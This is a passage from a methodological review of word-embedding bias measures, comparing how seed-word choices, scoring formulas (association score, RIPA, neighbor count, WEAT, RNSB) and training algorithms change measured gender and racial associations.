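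Joseph and Morgan, by contrast, found that a term's frequency did not consistently predict how accurately embeddings ranked it. But they included only terms that people use often on Twitter or Wikipedia, so frequency varied less and any effect would have been harder to detect. Researchers who compare common names with rare ones can't rely on that result.

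## The seed words that define a dimension

Joseph and Morgan assume that seed words are only part of the measuring procedure. If so, the pairs *he*/*she* and *father*/*mother* are two ways to measure the same dimension, gender. But the pairs might instead define two different dimensions, and a word could then score differently on each without either score being wrong.

### Two instruments or two dimensions

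One argument for a single gender dimension is that the difference vectors of gendered word pairs point in similar directions. Zhang and colleagues computed these differences in the Google News vectors for the ten gender pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used. The cosine between two of the differences averaged .5, compared with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of .09 for randomly chosen words. The ten pairs clearly have something in common, most likely gender.

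If each difference vector consists of a part that all the pairs share and a part of its own, a cosine of .5 also means that the shared part makes up only half of the vector's squared length. The rest can come from features specific to a pair, such as child-rearing for *mother* and *father* or an informal style for *gal* and *guy*.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that helps separate the two readings. They used each pair to assign a gender to 58 personality-trait words, such as *compassionate* and *assertive*, which a 1974 psychological inventory classes as feminine or masculine. They did the same for 26 animal words with a definite sex, such as *hen* and *rooster*. The table gives the agreement with the correct answers as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

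| Seed pair (association score) | Personality traits | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| *she*, *he* | .35 | .54 |
| *woman*, *man* | .07 | .54 |
| *mother*, *father* | .45 | .23 |
| *female*, *male* | .01 | .08 |

*Mother* and *father* did best of all ten pairs on the traits but worse than most on the animals, while *woman* and *man* did the opposite. The two pairs seem to define different dimensions, because if they differed only in quality, a pair that did well on one list should do well on the other. The feminine traits include *tender*, *gentle* and *warm*, which writers probably use more often about mothers than about women in general. The animal list is short, though, and the gap between .54 and .23 is due to four words.

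*Female* and *male* did badly on both lists, so they seem to be a poor measure of any kind of gender. This may be because writers add these adjectives mainly when someone's gender is unexpected, as in *male nurse*. This also fits the drop of about .5 in survey accuracy with Joseph and Morgan's slider words, which included *male* and *female*.

For race, researchers often choose between ambiguous group labels and names. Using names to avoid the ambiguity can also change what is measured, because writers use labels when discussing a group, for example in an article on unemployment, and names when discussing a person. A corpus could link the labels to poverty and the names to sport, and both scores would correctly describe the text.

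Names also carry information unrelated to race. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) cites earlier work by Sedoc and Ungar in which names and pronouns gave different directions for the same intended dimension, and some directions captured age instead of gender. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People* (Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman, 2022) mentions a related finding for the contextual model BERT, where the less frequent names of minorities lay closer to unpleasant words.

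Researchers can decide between the readings by adding more seeds of each kind. If pronouns and kinship words are noisy measures of one dimension, the scores from ten pronoun pairs and ten kinship pairs should be closer to each other than the scores from one pair of each. If the two kinds still give different scores, but pairs within each kind give similar ones, the researchers are measuring two dimensions and should name them separately.

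### Ten gender pairs and 320 professions

For their main test, Zhang and colleagues scored 320 professions in the Google News vectors with each of the ten pairs. They used three formulas: the association score, RIPA and a count of the gendered words among a word's 100 nearest neighbors. They then treated each pair as an annotator who labels every profession male or female, and calculated how far the ten annotators agreed. Kappa is

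κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They also counted how often changing the pair moved a profession's score by more than one standard deviation, calculated from the scores of 48,088 common words.

| | Association score | RIPA | Neighbor count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on direction across ten pairs | .45 | .42 | .29 |
| Pair changes that move a score by over one standard deviation | 69% | 66% | 71% |
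| Agreement of singular and plural | .46 | .52 | .56 |
| Agreement of lowercase and capitalized word | .58 | .55 | .66 |
| Agreement of lowercase word and all capitals | .29 | .32 | .40 |

If male and female labels are about equally common, a kappa of .45 means that two seed pairs give the same label to roughly 73 percent of the professions. Only about a quarter of professions had the same direction with all ten pairs under the association score or RIPA, and fewer than 15 percent did under the neighbor count. Under RIPA, *surgeon* is male with the seeds *she* and *he* but female with *woman* and *man*.

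These kappas are close to what the angles between the pairs imply. Two directions with a cosine of .5 are 60 degrees apart, so a word vector pointing in a random direction has a 60/180, or one in three, chance of falling on the male side of one and the female side of the other. This corresponds to a kappa of .33. The pairs agreed slightly more about the professions than they would about random words. Zhang and colleagues also found that the more parallel two pairs' difference vectors were, the more the pairs agreed about the professions.

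Ethayarajh and colleagues argued that RIPA is robust to a change of seed pair if the two pairs' difference vectors are roughly the same, and gave *man*/*woman* and *king*/*queen* as an example. When Zhang and colleagues swapped one of these pairs for the other, the measured gender association reversed for 91 of the 320 professions.

Kappa counts a move from just above zero to just below it as a full disagreement, although both scores are nearly neutral. The sizes of the changes are therefore more informative, and they are surprisingly large. Of the changes, 69 percent exceed one standard deviation. Only about 48 percent would do so if the scores from two pairs were unrelated and varied as much as the scores of common words do. Either professions vary more than common words, or some pairs move professions as a group toward one gender.

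A little of the change in association scores comes from the lengths of the difference vectors. *Man* and *woman* have a cosine of .77 in these word vectors, and *he* and *she* have a cosine of .61, so the difference vector for the pronouns is 1.3 times as long. A word at the same angle to both difference vectors therefore scores 30 percent higher with the pronouns. RIPA removes this effect by scaling the difference vector to length 1, and 66 percent of the changes were still large under RIPA.

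When the pair was held constant, RIPA and the association score agreed on direction with an average kappa of .83. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of pair matters more than the choice between these two formulas. This agrees with Joseph and Morgan's finding about formulas but casts doubt on their finding about seed words.

### Singular, plural and capitalized words

The lower rows of the table come from a test of word forms. Zhang and colleagues used the 230 professions whose plural, capitalized and all-capitals forms all have vectors. They reasoned that people's beliefs about surgeons should not depend on whether the word is *surgeon* or *surgeons*. But with *she* and *he* as seeds, *surgeon* scored as male and *surgeons* as female on the association measure.

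Different forms of a word may reflect the same beliefs, but they appear in different contexts. A sentence about one surgeon often contains *he* or *she*, while a sentence about several surgeons contains *they*. Capitalized *Baker* is often a surname. Words in all capitals are rare outside headlines, so their vectors are trained on less text. The neighbor count was the least stable of the three formulas when the seeds changed, but the most stable when the word form changed, probably because different forms of a word share many neighbors.

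Capitalizing the seed words can also change the result. The professions' directions under *she* and *he* agreed with those under *She* and *He* at .65 for the association score and .80 for RIPA. For *gal* and *guy* against *Gal* and *Guy*, there was almost no agreement under the association score (.03). Both words are also first names when capitalized, so capitalizing them probably changed the dimension. Many researchers convert their text to lowercase, which mixes the two meanings without their noticing.

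### One question, six lists of women

Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 seed lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed from psychology or other social sciences. Some of the lists already contain the association they are meant to detect. One list for domestic work includes *mom* and *mum*, so any test that uses it to check whether a text associates women with housework will find that it does. A list for ugliness includes *fat* and *wrinkled*, and a widely used list of unpleasant words includes *poverty*, *jail* and *cancer*, which some texts may mention more often with particular groups for reasons other than dislike.

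They then imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained word vectors on Goodreads reviews, using about 25 million words on romances and 14 million on history and biography. They took six lists of words for women from five papers and computed the cosine between each list's average vector and the average vector of a set of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results in the romance reviews but widely varying results in the history and biography reviews, so the scholar would find a clear difference between the genres with some lists and none with others.

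The lists contain very different words. One consists of *woman*, *she*, *her* and similar words. Another starts with *lady*, *nun*, *heroine* and *actress*. A third contains *baker*, *nanny*, *socialite* and other words that are stereotypically female but don't mean a woman. Someone who uses the third list is measuring the reputation of certain jobs, so a different result doesn't show that the method is faulty. Disagreement among the lists of pronouns and family words would be more troubling.

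The example also leaves out the comparison with men. If biographies mention mothers and fathers mostly when they die, both words will lie near unpleasant ones, and a female list with many family words will look negative. The association score subtracts the similarity to male words, which might remove much of this variation. The experiment therefore shows how unstable a plain similarity can be, but it probably overstates how unstable a difference between two matched lists is.

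### Shuffled pairs and similar lists

In another experiment, Antoniak and Mimno kept the same seed words and changed only how they were paired. They used vectors trained on 8,888 *New York Times* articles and computed the principal components of the differences between the vectors in each pair. With the usual gender pairs, the first component explained far more variance than any other. When the same words were paired at random, no component dominated, and the words at the two ends of the first component no longer divided clearly into female and male.

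*He* minus *she* and *man* minus *woman* differ mainly in gender. *He* minus *woman* also contrasts a pronoun with a noun, and *man* minus *she* has the same gender difference but contrasts a noun with a pronoun. If the difference between pronouns and nouns is larger than the gender difference, the first principal component captures the pronoun-noun difference instead of gender.

Pairing does not affect the mean difference, so the experiment counts against Bolukbasi and colleagues' formula and RIPA with several pairs, but not against the association score. Pairing does matter in a common refinement of the mean difference. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* scales each pair's difference to length 1 before averaging, so that a pair of very dissimilar words doesn't outweigh the others, and the original lengths depend on which words are paired.

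Shuffling the pairs did not always weaken the first component. For the social-class pairs of Kozlowski and colleagues, such as *richest* and *poorest*, the first component explained *more* variance after shuffling. For lists of names, shuffling made no significant difference, as expected, since nothing links a particular Chinese surname to a particular Hispanic one. The result for class suggests caution in using explained variance to judge the quality of seed pairs. A high value means that the words in each pair differ in a consistent direction, which may not be the one the researcher intended.

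Antoniak and Mimno also asked whether two lists can be too similar to define a dimension. They generated random lists, each made of one noun and its four nearest neighbors, and measured the similarity of two lists by the cosine between their average vectors. In vectors trained on Wikipedia articles, the first component tended to explain less variance when the two lists were more similar (a correlation of −.67). Among published lists, those of names typical of Black and White Americans were more similar to each other than those of words for Black and White roles, and their first component explained less variance.

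Simple geometry predicts that the first principal component explains less of the variance in the pair differences when the two lists have more similar averages. Suppose each pair's difference is the sum of the difference between the list averages, with squared length D², and a part of its own, with squared length N², that points in a new direction for each pair. With many pairs, the first component explains about D²/(D² + N²) of the variance. If N² is .5, this share is 67 percent when D² is 1 and 33 percent when D² is .25. When D² is small, the variance comes mostly from differences specific to each pair. The number of pairs also matters. Five pairs have at most five components, so the first explains at least 20 percent, while with ten pairs the minimum is 10 percent.

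Zhang and colleagues describe a related problem with the best-known analogy in the field, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". A program solves the analogy by subtracting *man* from *computer programmer*, adding *woman* and finding the nearest other word. *Man* and *woman* are so similar that the vector hardly moves, and *homemaker*, with a cosine of .50 to *computer programmer*, was already close. The same procedure completes "man is to apple as woman is to" with *apples*. Across 550 word pairs unrelated to gender, it found the expected partner 22 percent of the time, and 76 percent of the time when the partner was a plural. The analogy is therefore poor evidence of bias, regardless of the two occupations' gender scores.

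Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the experiments, writing all the code themselves because the original was not public. They confirmed that women's similarity to unpleasant words varies greatly from list to list and that shuffling the gender pairs spoils the first component. In their shuffled version, *she* and *his* were next to each other at one end.

The correlation between similarity and explained variance was again negative for Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, but it was close to zero or slightly positive in the two sets of Goodreads reviews. In the geometry above, the accidental part N² must have differed between lists in a way that canceled the effect of D². Similar lists did consistently worse on another measure, coherence. Antoniak and Mimno define it by ranking the whole vocabulary along the direction and taking the distance between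 the two lists' average ranks. One published pair of surname lists for Black and White Americans, both of which include *harris* and *robinson*, had a coherence of only .05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why Joseph and Morgan found a smaller effect

Zhang and colleagues used single pairs, while many of the lists in the survey comparison contain several words at each end. Averaging makes lists more alike. If any two pairs have difference vectors of equal length with a cosine of c, and two lists contain k pairs each with none in common, the cosine between the lists' mean differences is

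kc / [1 + (k − 1)c]

With c = .5, the value in the Google News vectors, this gives:

| Pairs in each list | Cosine between the two directions | Random words that change sides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .50 | 33% |
| 2 | .67 | 27% |
| 5 | .83 | 19% |
| 10 | .91 | 14% |

Published lists also overlap because many researchers reuse each other's words, which brings the lists' directions still closer together. Much of the instability that Zhang and colleagues found would therefore disappear in a study that averages ten pairs, unless the pairs on one list all shared a second meaning, since averaging preserves whatever the pairs have in common. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) study this kind of agreement among seeds, which they call internal consistency, in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*.

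The studies also measured different outcomes, so their results can both be right. Joseph and Morgan correlated scores with survey answers, and that correlation stays the same if every profession shifts equally toward the female side. Zhang and colleagues would count such a shift as a change for every profession, and many professions would move from the male side to the female side. The choice of seeds is therefore less of a concern when ranking occupations than when stating that surgeons are on the male side.

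Small training texts may contribute to the variation among seed lists, but the variation also appears with large ones. Antoniak and Mimno's texts range from 7 million to 99 million words, while Joseph and Morgan's models learned from billions. Seed words that occur only a few dozen times in a small corpus have unreliable vectors. But Antoniak and Mimno saw similar variation among the lists of women, and similar effects of shuffling, in the Google News vectors, which are the only ones Zhang and colleagues used. A large corpus makes each seed's vector more precise, but *mother* and *she* still differ in meaning.

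The choice of seed words had little effect in the survey comparison, and this probably holds for averaged lists of carefully chosen gender words when only the order of the scores matters. There isn't enough evidence to say the same for single pairs of seed words, for the direction or size of a bias, or for dimensions for which Joseph and Morgan tried only one list.

### Adjusting the direction with human ratings

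Instead of searching for better seeds, a researcher can correct the direction with words that people have already rated. In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Katrin Erk and Marianna Apidianaki look for a direction f on which each rated word's position matches its rating y as closely as possible:

w · f ≈ ay + b

The constants a and b convert between the two scales. The ratings alone are not enough to determine a direction. A GloVe vector has 300 numbers, and most of the categories have about 50 rated words, so many directions fit the ratings perfectly. The program found a perfect fit even after the ratings were randomly reassigned to the wrong words. The best version therefore also uses the seeds, treating them as extra words with extreme ratings and penalizing directions that are far from the one the seeds define.

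They tested this on ratings of properties such as the danger of animals, the cost of clothing and the gender of professions, dividing the words into five parts and predicting each part from the other four. With GloVe vectors, the seeds alone ordered 64 percent of word pairs correctly, and the combined method ordered 80 percent correctly. Accuracy rose by an average of 27.3 points in the fifth of cases where the seeds alone did worst, and by 1.7 points in the fifth where they did best. For the gender of professions, accuracy rose from 85 to 86 percent.

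The figure of 80 percent somewhat overstates how well the method works. Most of the comparisons are between a new word and a word from the training data, and the fitted direction already places the training words almost correctly. A method that placed the training words perfectly and every new word exactly in the middle would get about 75 percent of those comparisons right without using any information about the new words. The prediction errors are a better measure of the gain. On the standardized ratings, guessing the average every time gives a mean squared error of about 1, and the combined method had an error of .7 with GloVe. That is a real improvement, but it corresponds to a correlation of perhaps .55 with the ratings of new words. With vectors from BERT, the error was 2.0, which is worse than guessing the average.

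Erk and Apidianaki used ratings from cognitive science, and they caution that in social science the raters may have biases of their own. A direction fitted to people's beliefs about race will agree better with those beliefs, but it becomes harder to tell whether the agreement comes from the text or from the raters. Neu, Dillon and Erk have since built directions from ratings without any seeds, to study how the meaning of verbs, such as verbs of movement, affects their grammar.

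### Testing a list before using it

Other researchers have developed checks that need no ratings. Lucy and colleagues leave out one seed at a time, build the direction from the rest and test whether the omitted word falls nearer to its own end. This catches a seed with a dominant second meaning, such as *guy* in a text full of people named Guy, but it would miss the problem if all the seeds shared the same unintended meaning.

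In *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2026), Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues propose a reliability score based on artificial documents whose word probabilities shift step by step. The score, which the function *test_anchors* calculates, indicates how well the seed words mark a dimension compared with other words. In *Forging Better Axes* (2023), Boutyline and Johnston evaluate ways of building dimensions and try to improve them. *Bias Silhouette Analysis* tests how accurately and robustly a word list distinguishes a biased embedding model from an unbiased one.

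These checks can identify unreliable seeds, but a reliable list may still measure something other than what the researcher intended. For example, sub-Saharan African and European names did best in *Anchoring race*, but a dimension built from them could be the wrong one for measuring attitudes toward Black Americans, most of whom have American names.

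## Where scoring formulas disagree

Joseph and Morgan found that the choice of scoring formula hardly affected how accurately word embeddings reflected survey results. A year later, Du and colleagues reported nearly the opposite for gender. In their experiments, different gender pairs gave fairly consistent scores, but different formulas "fail to agree with one another". Whether the two findings conflict depends on what kind of agreement each study measured.

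### Three formulas as three raters

Du and colleagues trained word vectors on Wikipedia articles and on two Reddit forums, AskScience and AskHistorians, using both GloVe and skip-gram. For each combination of text and algorithm, they trained 32 models that differed only in their random starting values, for a total of 192. They scored words with 23 gender pairs and three formulas: the association score, RIPA and a count of the gendered words among a word's 100 nearest neighbors. Their word lists ranged from 76 occupations to the full vocabulary.

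They then treated the formulas as raters scoring the same items. An intraclass correlation estimates the share of variance in the ratings that comes from differences between the items, and values below .5 are conventionally considered poor. Cronbach's alpha estimates how consistent the average of several ratings is, and .7 is usually considered acceptable.

| What varies | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|
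| Random starting values | Intraclass correlation | Above .6 for most words and gender pairs |
| Scoring formula | Intraclass correlation | Low for most words and gender pairs |
| Gender pair | Cronbach's alpha | Mostly .7 or higher |
| Word within a topic list, such as *algebra* and *geometry* for math | Cronbach's alpha | Mostly .7 or higher, but dependent on the text |

The math list, for example, was consistent in the AskScience vectors but often inconsistent in the AskHistorians vectors.

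### How formulas can correlate at .9 and still disagree

The same study reports that the formulas' scores for words correlate highly, at .923 for the association score and RIPA, .897 for the association score and the neighbor count, and .836 for RIPA and the neighbor count.

This is partly because Du and colleagues calculated agreement one word at a time. For *nurse*, agreement is high if the gender pairs that make *nurse* look most female under one formula also do so under the others. Survey accuracy, by contrast, depends on comparing different identity terms while the seed words stay fixed.

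Suppose all word vectors have length 1, and *nurse* has a cosine of .20 with the direction from *he* to *she* and .24 with the direction from *man* to *woman*. These cosines are also its RIPA scores. The association score multiplies each cosine by the length of the pair's difference vector, which is .88 for the pronouns and .68 for the nouns in the Google News vectors, giving .18 and .16. *Nurse* therefore scores as more female with the nouns under RIPA, but with the pronouns under the association score. For either pair, the multiplier is the same for every word, so both formulas rank *nurse*, *teacher* and *engineer* in the same order.

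This can't be the whole explanation, because Du and colleagues also found low agreement when they calculated it across words for one gender pair at a time, which is much closer to the comparison behind survey accuracy.

The rest may come from the formulas' units. PyReliMRI's *Intraclass Correlation Functions*, the documentation of a statistics package, gives the version of the statistic that Du and colleagues used for formulas as

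ICC(3,1) = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_v²)

Here σ_r² is the variance between the items and σ_v² is the remaining variance, not counting constant differences between raters. Two formulas therefore agree perfectly if one scores every word .1 higher than the other. But if one formula's scores are exactly ten times the other's, their intraclass correlation is only .20, even though their correlation is 1.

The three formulas use very different units. In the Google News vectors, Zhang and colleagues found standard deviations of .053 for the association score, .239 for RIPA and .431 for the neighbor count. Combined with Du and colleagues' three correlations, these spreads give an intraclass correlation of about .48, which counts as poor. If all three formulas had the same spread, the intraclass correlation would be about .89.

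Du and colleagues write that formulas should agree in sign and "normalised magnitude", but they don't describe putting the scores on a common scale. Their public code should show whether they did. If they didn't, much of the low agreement comes from the formulas' different units, which have no effect on survey accuracy.

The comparison between formulas and gender pairs is also uneven. The intraclass correlation describes how well a single formula represents all three, while Cronbach's alpha describes the average of all 23 pairs. For k pairs with equal variances and an average correlation r̄,

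α = k r̄ / [1 + (k − 1) r̄]

With 23 gender pairs, alpha reaches .7 when the average correlation between two pairs is only .09. Three formulas with an intraclass correlation of .48 would have an alpha of about .73. So the formulas may agree better than the gender pairs do when both are compared on the same measure. Because many weakly correlated pairs can still produce an alpha of .7, the pairs could pass Du and colleagues' test even though Zhang and colleagues found that single pairs often disagree.

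Du and colleagues used a regression to find out why the formulas agree more on some words than on others. The training algorithm explained 43 percent of the variance, properties of the words such as frequency explained 6 percent, and the training text explained 3 percent. The regression compared only two algorithms, GloVe and skip-gram, so the 43 percent may not hold for others. Some of the algorithm's effect could also come from differences in units, because RIPA scores depend on the lengths of the vectors, and different algorithms produce vectors of different lengths. In the calculation above, making the RIPA scores four times as widely spread lowers the intraclass correlation from .48 to .37, even though the correlations between formulas stay the same.

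The high correlations between formulas do not prove that the formulas match surveys equally well. If RIPA scores correlate .60 with a survey and .836 with the neighbor count, the neighbor count's correlation with the survey could be anywhere from .06 to .94. Joseph and Morgan compared RIPA and the association score with surveys and found little difference in accuracy, but they did not test the neighbor count.

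### The company a word keeps

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, introduced the neighbor count because they suspected that hard debiasing hides gender bias without removing it. In the version that Du and colleagues used, the score of a word w is

N(w) = (number of male neighbors − number of female neighbors) / k

where k is the number of nearest neighbors, usually 100. A neighbor counts as male or female according to its own position between *he* and *she*.

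After hard debiasing, every neutral word scores 0 on the gender direction, so a projection score shows no bias. Gonen and Goldberg looked up each word's neighbors in the debiased vectors, but used the original vectors to measure those neighbors' gender associations. They found that the tendency of words to have neighbors with the same gender association mostly remained.

| Test | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
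|---|---|---|
| Correlation of neighbor count with original bias, 26,189 words | .741 | .686 |
| The same correlation for occupations | .747 | .606 |
| Accuracy of sorting the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy of a classifier that learned from 1,000 gendered words and predicted 4,000 others | 98.3% | 88.9% |

The reason is that gender contributes only a small part of the similarity between two words. If w and v have length 1 and g is the gender direction, their cosine after debiasing is

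new cos(w, v) = [w · v − (w · g)(v · g)] / √{[1 − (w · g)²] [1 − (v · g)²]}

If *nurse* and *receptionist* have a cosine of .60 with each other and .30 each with the female end of the gender direction g, removing g lowers their similarity only to .51/.91 = .56. Both words then score 0 for gender but are still neighbors.

A projection measures whether *nurse* is closer to *she* than to *he*, while the neighbor count measures whether *nurse* resembles other words that are closer to *she*. Choosing the neighbor count therefore partly changes the kind of association a researcher measures. Gonen and Goldberg consider the association with other gendered words more dangerous in practice. A résumé-screening program that never sees an applicant's gender could still learn to reject résumés that contain stereotypically female words.

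However, words can be neighbors because they share a topic. *Nurse* is close to other caring jobs, and if writers associate most of those jobs with women, *nurse* will have a female score regardless of what they write about nurses. The neighbor count also uses a projection to assign each neighbor a gender, so the two methods are not independent. They mostly agree in ordinary vectors (correlations of .74 and .90) but disagree in vectors altered to make the projection zero.

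Ethayarajh and colleagues defend debiasing by projection. They prove that removing every direction defined by the chosen gender pairs has the same effect as training on text with no bias toward either word in those pairs. This holds only if the vectors keep their original lengths and reproduce the word counts perfectly. The proof covers only the chosen pairs, so a word that is neutral between *man* and *woman* may still be biased toward *policeman* or *policewoman*. The researchers suggest that this may explain Gonen and Goldberg's clusters.

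### Steering WEAT with the seed words

Ethayarajh and colleagues are much more critical of WEAT. Besides its dependence on equally common seed words, they object that a researcher can choose seeds to get almost any result. They demonstrate this with *door* and *curtain*:

| Seed words | Test statistic | Effect size | p-value | Conclusion from WEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *masculine*, *feminine* | .021 | 2 | 0 | *door* is more male |
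| *woman*, *man* | .071 | 2 | 0 | *door* is more female |
| *girlish*, *boyish* | −.042 | −2 | .5 | inconclusive |

The change of direction between the first two rows is a real problem, but the impressive effect sizes and p-values are weak evidence. With one word in each group, the effect size is always 2 or −2. Two words can be assigned to two groups in only two ways, so p can only be 0 or .5, unless the words tie. Caliskan and colleagues used several words per group, which makes such extreme results much less likely by accident, although a researcher could still select favorable lists on purpose.

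The example also shows more about seed words than about WEAT's formula, because the cosine with the mean difference, which is proportional to the association score, would reverse in the same way. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect RIPA to resist such manipulation, but their demonstration includes only WEAT results. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the direction of a profession's bias was slightly less consistent across gender pairs under RIPA than under the association score.

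### Bias in shuffled text

Another way to test a formula is to apply it to text with no associations. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, randomly shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia five times and trained vectors on each version. Shuffling preserves how often each word occurs but destroys its contexts, so every word's gender score should be close to zero.

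The association score failed this test. In both skip-gram and GloVe vectors, frequent words scored as male, and the effect was large for words that occur more than about 10,000 times. In GloVe, rare words also scored as female. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the formula picks up a difference in how often the seed words occur, since *he* appears 11.8 million times in their text and *she* only 3.5 million.

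They compared the association score with a formula that uses word counts and no vectors:

log [P(x | A) / P(x | B)]

The count-based score uses the ratio of P(x | A), the probability of finding the word x near any of the female seeds, to P(x | B), the probability of finding it near any of the male ones. In the shuffled texts, this score leaned slightly male at all frequencies but showed no clear dependence on frequency. In theory, RIPA with one seed pair approximates the same kind of ratio, but the experiment did not test whether it is equally resistant to frequency effects in practice. Count-based scores are noisy for rare words, and they miss similarities between words that share contexts but never appear together.

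In the companion study *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) kept the text in order and deleted random sentences containing *he*. This made *he* rarer without systematically changing its contexts. They then scored 4,384 words for gender.

When *he* becomes rarer in the training text, the effect on how well bias scores match survey results depends on the embedding algorithm. In FastText vectors, the average score moved toward the female side for words of every frequency. If all words shift by the same amount, their correlation with a survey stays the same. In GloVe vectors, frequent and rare words moved in opposite directions, which changed their order. When *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*.

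That is an extreme case, because at the lowest setting *he* occurred about 10,000 times and *she* more than 3 million times, an imbalance not found in ordinary text. But seed words for other dimensions can differ more in frequency than the usual gender pairs, and Valentini and colleagues found the same patterns for *african* and *european* and for *rich* and *poor*. Eight of the twelve models in Joseph and Morgan's comparison were GloVe models, so frequency effects may have lowered some of their correlations.

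### Ranking embedding models by bias

Formulas that rank words in the same order within one embedding model can still rank different models as the most biased. *WEFE* (Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez, 2020) ranked seven models with four metrics: WEAT's test statistic, WEAT's effect size, Garg and colleagues' difference of distances, and Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB). It used 7 sets of word lists for gender, 9 for ethnicity and 9 for religion.

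RNSB works differently from the other three. A classifier learns to separate two lists of words, such as negative and positive ones, and then gives every group word a probability of being negative. After scaling these probabilities to add up to 1, the metric measures how far they are from being equal:

RNSB = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / U(w)]

P(w) is the scaled probability for the word w, and U(w) is 1 divided by the number of words. Suppose the classifier gives *she* and *he* a probability of .6 and *woman* and *man* a probability of .2. The group averages for women and men are equal, so comparing them shows no bias. RNSB is .13 because it also counts differences between words for the same group.

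Badilla and colleagues' published rankings give the following rank correlations:

| Metrics | Gender | Ethnicity | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT statistic and WEAT effect size | .79 | .89 | .57 |
| WEAT statistic and distances | .61 | .32 | −.25 |
| WEAT statistic and RNSB | .43 | .32 | .18 |
| WEAT effect size and distances | .75 | .36 | .32 |
| WEAT effect size and RNSB | .61 | .14 | .29 |
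| Distances and RNSB | .89 | .75 | .50 |

The average rank correlation between formulas falls from .68 for gender to .46 for ethnicity and .27 for religion. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about .79 to be statistically significant, so the individual values are imprecise. Some models also have nearly equal scores, so a tiny change can swap their ranks. Still, the decline suggests that agreement about gender doesn't carry over to other dimensions.

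The association score and the difference of distances are nearly equivalent only when vectors have length 1, which may be why WEAT and the difference of distances show low agreement. Doubling the length of every vector in a model doubles its distance scores but leaves its cosines unchanged. This probably explains the results for LexVec, one of the seven models. By distances, it was the most biased model for gender, ethnicity and religion, but by WEAT's test statistic it was the second least biased for ethnicity and the third least biased for religion. These rankings don't contradict Joseph and Morgan, because scaling all the vectors in a single model affects all words equally and doesn't change survey accuracy.

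*Evaluating Gender Bias in Hindi-English Machine Translation* (2021) reports an even sharper disagreement, with WEAT and RNSB ranking three sets of vectors in exactly opposite order. With only three sets, this would happen by chance one time in six. Researchers still use these metrics side by side. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (2026), for example, applies WEAT, RNSB and the difference of distances to emojis with different skin tones.

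### Contextual models

Contextual models require more choices, because a word has no single vector. A researcher has to put *nurse* into a sentence and decide which of the resulting vectors represents it. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) tested how much these choices matter in BERT and related models.

Researchers drew 20 random sets of ten stereotypically female professions and 20 sets of stereotypically male ones, then scored them with a version of WEAT, using different sentence templates that were supposed to carry no meaning of their own. When they represented each word by the vector of a marker at the start of the sentence, the scores from "This is the …" and "That is the …" correlated at only .55, and those from "There is the …" and "The … is there" at −.07. Using the vector of the word itself raised these correlations to .97 and .47.

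Range restriction may have lowered all these values. The sets were random draws from the same lists, so their true levels of bias probably differed little. But this applies to both ways of choosing the vector, so it doesn't explain why the word's own vector gave more consistent results.

Delobelle and colleagues also compared whole metrics across five language models. Three versions of WEAT, which differ mainly in the vectors they use, correlated with one another at .76 to .89. A metric based on the probabilities a model assigns to words such as *he* and *she* correlated with the WEAT versions at −.14 to −.49. Another probability-based metric, CrowS-Pairs, correlated with the WEAT versions at .50 to .94. With five models, only correlations above about .88 are statistically significant, so these results are weak evidence about any particular pair of metrics.

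Delobelle and colleagues recommend avoiding metrics that use embeddings directly, partly because the results also vary with the choice of vector. The Python toolkit *FairLangProc* (2025) still includes one such metric, WEAT, for words, sentences and contextual vectors, but users have to write their own code to select the vector.

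## How the vector space itself shifts the scores

A bias score can change when the vectors come from a different algorithm or training text, even if the words and scoring formula stay the same. In *Are We Consistently Biased?*, Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) ran the original WEAT tests on vectors that several algorithms had learned from English Wikipedia. The table shows effect sizes for four of the tests. CBOW is the version of word2vec that predicts a missing word from its neighbors.

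| Test | CBOW | GloVe | FastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| Math and arts, male and female words | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.67 |
| European American and African American names, pleasant and unpleasant | −.28 | 1.16 | −.09 |

CBOW, GloVe and FastText give very similar scores on careers and families. On race, GloVe shows a large bias, while the other two have negative scores that aren't significant. Lauscher and Glavaš suggest that FastText is less affected by social associations because it also learns from the letters within words, but this doesn't explain why CBOW, which doesn't use letters, shows no significant racial bias either.

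The rarity of the names may better explain the variation. Many of the names in the race tests are uncommon, while the career test uses common ones such as *John* and *Lisa*. Scores on an age test with names such as *Gertrude* varied about as much as those on the race tests, from 1.17 in GloVe to −.61 in FastText.

Lauscher and Glavaš also kept the algorithm fixed at GloVe and changed the text. The race effect was 1.2 for Wikipedia, 1.5 for web pages and 1.1 for tweets, so the text mattered much less than the algorithm. The text mattered more for math and arts, where the three algorithms differed by only .14 but the effect fell from 1.2 in Wikipedia to −.2 in tweets. Whether the text or the algorithm matters more therefore depends on which bias a researcher measures.

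### The number of dimensions

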